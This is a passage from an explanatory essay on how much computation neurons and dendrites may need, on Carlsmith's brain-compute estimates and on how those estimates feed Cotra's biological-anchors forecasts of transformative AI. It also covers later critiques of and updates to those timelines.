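The example counts the operations in a single pass over all 1,000 inputs, whether or not a spike has arrived at them. Carlsmith's baseline for synapses is much lower because it counts only the spikes that arrive. If each of a neuron's 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP. A simulation that recomputes 100 subunits every millisecond performs 100 nonlinear operations for that one addition. Carlsmith therefore warns that 100 or 1,000 extra nonlinearities per neuron could raise the compute estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

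The table below combines his set-up with the 10 FLOPs per nonlinearity from the tree example. The totals are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's estimates. For 100 subunits, each millisecond requires 1 addition for the new spike, 1,000 FLOPs for the nonlinearities, 100 additions at the cell body and 10 FLOPs for the final nonlinearity, for a total of 1,111 FLOPs.

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
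|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | 11 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 subunits, all recomputed | 66 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40 subunits, all recomputed | 451 | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 subunits, all recomputed | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 subunits, all recomputed | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 subunits, recomputing only the one that received a spike | 22 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

With 100 subunits, the full update takes about 100 times as much computation as the point neuron, as Carlsmith's warning implies. But the point neuron in the table takes so little computation that the total is only about that of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at the top of his range. A version with 40 subunits, roughly the number in the 2003 model, falls inside the range. To reach ten times the top of the range, the model would need one subunit per input, which no study of real or simulated neurons has suggested.

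The last row shows how much computation a more efficient simulation might save, but it leaves out decay between spikes. The effect of an input fades over tens of milliseconds, so a subunit's output changes even when no new input arrives. In this example, each subunit receives a spike about every 100 milliseconds. If the computer waited for the next spike before updating, it would keep counting input that had long since faded. One compromise is to update the subunits every 10 milliseconds and the cell body every millisecond. This averages 121 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, but makes the timing of events in the dendrites less precise. The example also ignores learning and inhibition, and many neurons have far more than 1,000 inputs.

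Carlsmith mentions other possible ways to reduce the computation. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several time-steps and then computing all the spikes it would have fired in that period. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate seems to count the firing calculation only when the neuron fires. If either approach works, it would reduce the computation needed for both the cell body and the subunits.

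Some modellers update every synapse at every time-step as well. At 1 FLOP per update, the synapses alone take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Ten subunits add 11% to that baseline, so the tree argument works as Amodei intended. Dendrites can raise an estimate by a large proportion only when its figure for synapses is low.

### Figures far above the range

Some researchers think dendrites could require much more computation. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that active dendrites could conceivably require 1 to 5 orders of magnitude more computation than a model that simply adds up its inputs. The hundredfold increase in the table is two orders of magnitude. An increase of five orders of magnitude would require a model much more complicated than one with a sigmoid on each branch.

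According to Carlsmith, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 estimate allowed 1,000 calculations per spike through a synapse to capture nonlinear interactions in dendrites, and arrived at 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality. Much of that total comes from his assumption about firing rates. He assumed 10¹⁴ connections, each with a reset time of 5 milliseconds and so able to carry up to 200 signals per second, and rounded the total to 10¹⁶ signals per second. Carlsmith's own range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, which at 1,000 calculations per spike gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The top of that range is about what the table gives for 1,000 subunits per neuron.

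Dettmers (2015) gives a higher estimate, which Carlsmith quotes as 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It includes possible computations by both dendrites and other mechanisms in the neuron, so it is not an estimate for dendrites alone.

The third high figure comes from the convolutional network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a simulated layer 5 cell. Carlsmith worked out how much computation it needs, using the version with seven layers of 128 units. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps for each of its 128 units, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers take about 3.4 million more. He rounds the total to 10 million such pairs per millisecond, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell and 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ cells. The lead researcher told him the calculation for one cell looked about right.

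Carlsmith calls this result interesting evidence for very high figures but gives it little weight on its own. He is wary of relying on a single study that he had not examined in depth, particularly in neuroscience. The work was also new and unpublished at the time, and he knew of no similar results. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network would probably be enough, and they released their data so that others could look for one. Their network also had to predict the membrane voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not require that much precision.

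Some of these reasons no longer apply, and another has become stronger. The study has since appeared in print, other groups have fitted networks to its data, and researchers have found a smaller network, the ELM neuron.

The convolutional network uses each parameter about once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition. If the smallest ELM neuron does the same, its 5,329 parameters require roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this leaves out some operations, such as updating the fading trace of each input. Even so, the better design lowers the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, though it is still about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

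Both totals are calculated as if every neuron in the brain were a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Carlsmith notes that about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and that most of those are granule cells with comparatively few synapses. If the cerebellar neurons took almost no computation to simulate, the totals would fall by a factor of five, and the total for the small network would be about 2 × 10¹⁷. On the other hand, a human neuron may have many more synapses than the simulated rat cell, and seems harder to imitate.

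Spieler and colleagues held the smaller networks to the same standard of precision, so their results can't establish whether that much precision is necessary. Work on the retina suggests how much this could matter. Carlsmith estimates that two deep-network models of retinal spiking would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when extended to the whole retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's detection of edges and motion takes only 10⁹ calculations per second. Moravec's figure leaves out the retina's other functions, but some of the gap is probably because reproducing a cell's spikes takes more computation than doing the cell's job.

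Energy use provides a different check. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and its cells get their energy by breaking down a molecule called ATP. Carlsmith estimates that they can use at most about 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the convolutional network would perform 20 FLOPs per molecule. Carlsmith expects that a useful operation in the brain uses at least one ATP molecule and that a single FLOP is enough to replace it. On that view, 2 × 10²¹ is far too high. The energy limit doesn't rule the figure out, though, because a computer might need many FLOPs to copy one physical process that uses little energy.

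### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith gives probabilities for models that perform the brain's tasks using a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. He describes these probabilities as rough, subjective guesses about unsettled science.

| Minimum FLOP/s needed to run the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | about 15% |
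| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | about 5% |

His median is around 10¹⁵. When he drops the requirement that the model resemble the brain, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of advanced AI draw on this analysis.

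Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require, and they affect how he divides the probability between the middle rows. Updating the simplest spiking models every millisecond already takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the second row leaves little room for dendrites. For the third row, he finds it plausible that the computation for firing decisions, including dendrites, falls between that of the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models. Two-layer neurons with 5 to 40 subunits fit there even if a computer updates every subunit each millisecond. He bases his case for the fourth row partly on the large networks fitted to neurons and partly on the possibility that synapses need updating at every time-step, not on the two-layer model.

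## How brain-compute estimates enter forecasts of advanced AI

When Carlsmith published his estimates in 2020, some computers already met them. Ten V100 processors, at about $10,000 each, could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of his range. Carlsmith therefore warns that his figures, even if correct, don't imply that AI will soon match the brain. A computer also needs enough memory and fast access to it, and someone has to create the software.

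In machine learning, software comes from training, which involves running a system many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it needs to label one picture. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil emphasised the date when hardware would match the brain, and argued separately that the software would follow. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to include the software by estimating how much computation training would take.

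She defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford that much.

### From running a model to training one

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's median. She expects artificial designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she centres her distribution for a transformative model on about ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The distribution is wide because she is unsure both about the brain's computing power and about how a model would compare with it.

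She turns this into a training requirement with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of FLOPs the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a human would get through in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must run to produce one useful data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model being trained to pick up new professions quickly might need months of experience before it was clear whether a change had helped.

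One of Cotra's examples is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOPs per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. With her values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Each data point takes 3,600 subjective seconds, so training requires about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which she prices at $200 million in 2020.

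She has no direct estimate of P for a transformative model, so she derives it from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they run, and she expects a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. She settles on a ratio of about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

### Six anchors, five of which use the brain

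Cotra applies this reasoning to several hypotheses, each anchored to a biological quantity, and weights them by how plausible she finds them. The last column below, derived from her formulas, shows the effect of multiplying the brain estimate by k.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect on training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | × k |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | × k^1.8 |
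| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | × k |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | × k^1.8 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | × k^1.8 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | none |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The short horizons run from a second to 17 minutes, the medium ones up to about 12 days, and the long ones from about nine hours to 32 years.

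The genome anchor bases F on the brain but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubts they could do so quickly.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. A discovery about pyramidal neurons would not change this total, since worms have no cortex. The other five anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, all use the figure for the human brain.

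### What a higher brain estimate does to the date

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to reach peak productivity, about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 10²⁴ FLOPs, only about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the game StarCraft. The total rises to 10²⁶ FLOPs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the figure from the convolutional network.

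Cotra raises the median about a thousandfold from 10²⁴, partly because artificial networks need far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then gives less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already have afforded, reasoning that one of them would probably have built a transformative model by now if so little were enough. This second adjustment moves the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and it would be smaller if the brain estimate were higher.

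If the computation available for training grows by a factor of g each year, a requirement k times larger takes ln k / ln g more years to meet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives recent values for g from the research group Epoch AI. Physical computation for training grows 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms make each FLOP about three times as productive each year, so "effective compute" grows 10.7-fold. The second figure suits Cotra's framework better, because she estimated the requirements for 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms reduce them.

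The table converts four factors into years of delay, starting from a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Factor k | Lifetime and genome, g = 3.6 | Lifetime and genome, g = 10.7 | Neural network, g = 3.6 | Neural network, g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (Carlsmith's ceiling from the tree argument) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 (100 subunits, updated every millisecond) | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
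| 1,000 (smallest ELM neuron) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 million (convolutional network) | 11.3 | 6.1 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The delays are longer for the neural-network anchors because F enters the calculation twice. A larger F increases the computation needed for each second of training, and it also implies more parameters, which need more data. With α at 0.8, training computation grows as F to the power 1.8. Cotra rounds this to about a hundredfold increase in training computation for a tenfold increase in FLOP/s.

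This second effect is probably too strong for dendrites. In the 2003 formula, each branch adds only one weight, αᵢ. A cell with 1,000 synapses and 40 subunits therefore has 1,040 weights, 4% more than a point neuron, however many FLOPs the subunits take. If the data requirement scales with the number of weights, it hardly changes, and the delay is close to the one in the lifetime columns. Cotra ties P to F because their ratio is fairly stable in ordinary networks, but she acknowledges that a design can use a lot of computation with few parameters.

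The delays also assume that the whole distribution shifts by k. Cotra's distribution is already wide enough to include two-layer neurons with 5 to 40 subunits, so someone who became convinced of that model would only move some probability towards the upper end and get a shorter delay. On the other hand, the calculation treats g as constant, and every factor would take longer to make up if spending on training rose more slowly.

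### Does the brain's computation tell us when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imagined dialogue that opens with Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's main argument is that a brain and an AI system use computation in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec assumed that people with enough computation would know how to turn it into intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks Cotra makes the same kind of assumption with more variables. He thinks the first successful design might not even have a parameter count and a data requirement in her sense. He also expected a scaled-up GPT-3, trained with the methods of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

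This was not an argument for waiting longer. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, by a route she had not modelled.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the forecast as a loose upper limit on when advanced AI will arrive in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The argument, which also appears in Cotra's report, is that by the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody will probably have built advanced AI that way or by a cheaper method. If a cheaper method does exist, the forecast date is too late but still useful as an upper limit. This defence works only if brute force would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky disputed.

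On this reading, a higher figure for the brain has a weaker effect than the table suggests. It raises the upper limit on the computing power AI might need, but gives no reason to think AI will take longer. Carlsmith compares his project to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Finding another 50,000 bricks inside the old bridge would make the builder less sure of having enough, but it would not make the new bridge any harder to build.

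### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which moved the model's estimate to 2030.

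The Astral Codex Ten retrospective attributes most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for a transformative model, and said she had spent less time on this than on any other main input. She and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Other factors were underestimated by smaller amounts, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

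The size of that error can be compared with the uncertainty about neurons. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, and Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴. Closing the gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. To bring the date forward as far by changing only the brain estimate, Cotra would have had to lower it by a factor of about 850. (This is simpler than her own calculation, in which growth varies over time.)

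In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn put different inputs into Cotra's model and concluded that advanced AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also objected that the model treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single fixed number, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had feared. According to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. The retrospective's case against the short horizon is less convincing. It rules out that horizon because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours, but the horizon length H measures how much experience each training example requires, not how long a task the trained model can do. Cotra expected that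 skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed. The approach he expected to stall has continued to improve with scale, and Astral Codex Ten found no paradigm shift by February 2026. But he also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and the first now looks right.

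### What forecasters use instead

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", still asks how much effective compute a milestone requires and when developers will have it. Its coding milestone is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they first based the compute requirement on tests by the evaluation group METR. These tests measure how long a coding task AI systems can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. Nobody knew what task length corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite length did.

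They have since added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives those companies' software engineers. They prefer the second, and they estimate how fast the speed-up minus one is doubling and extend the trend. For example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess over one doubled every year, they would work twice as fast after one year and three times as fast after two. None of these measures involves the brain, so a new estimate of what a neuron computes would not change the result.

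The group's forecast in November 2026 rests on evidence of the same kind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. All the group's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Paul Christiano, whose discussions with Cotra helped start the 2020 report, also revised his predictions after METR's findings. He now expects very rapid progress very soon (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).
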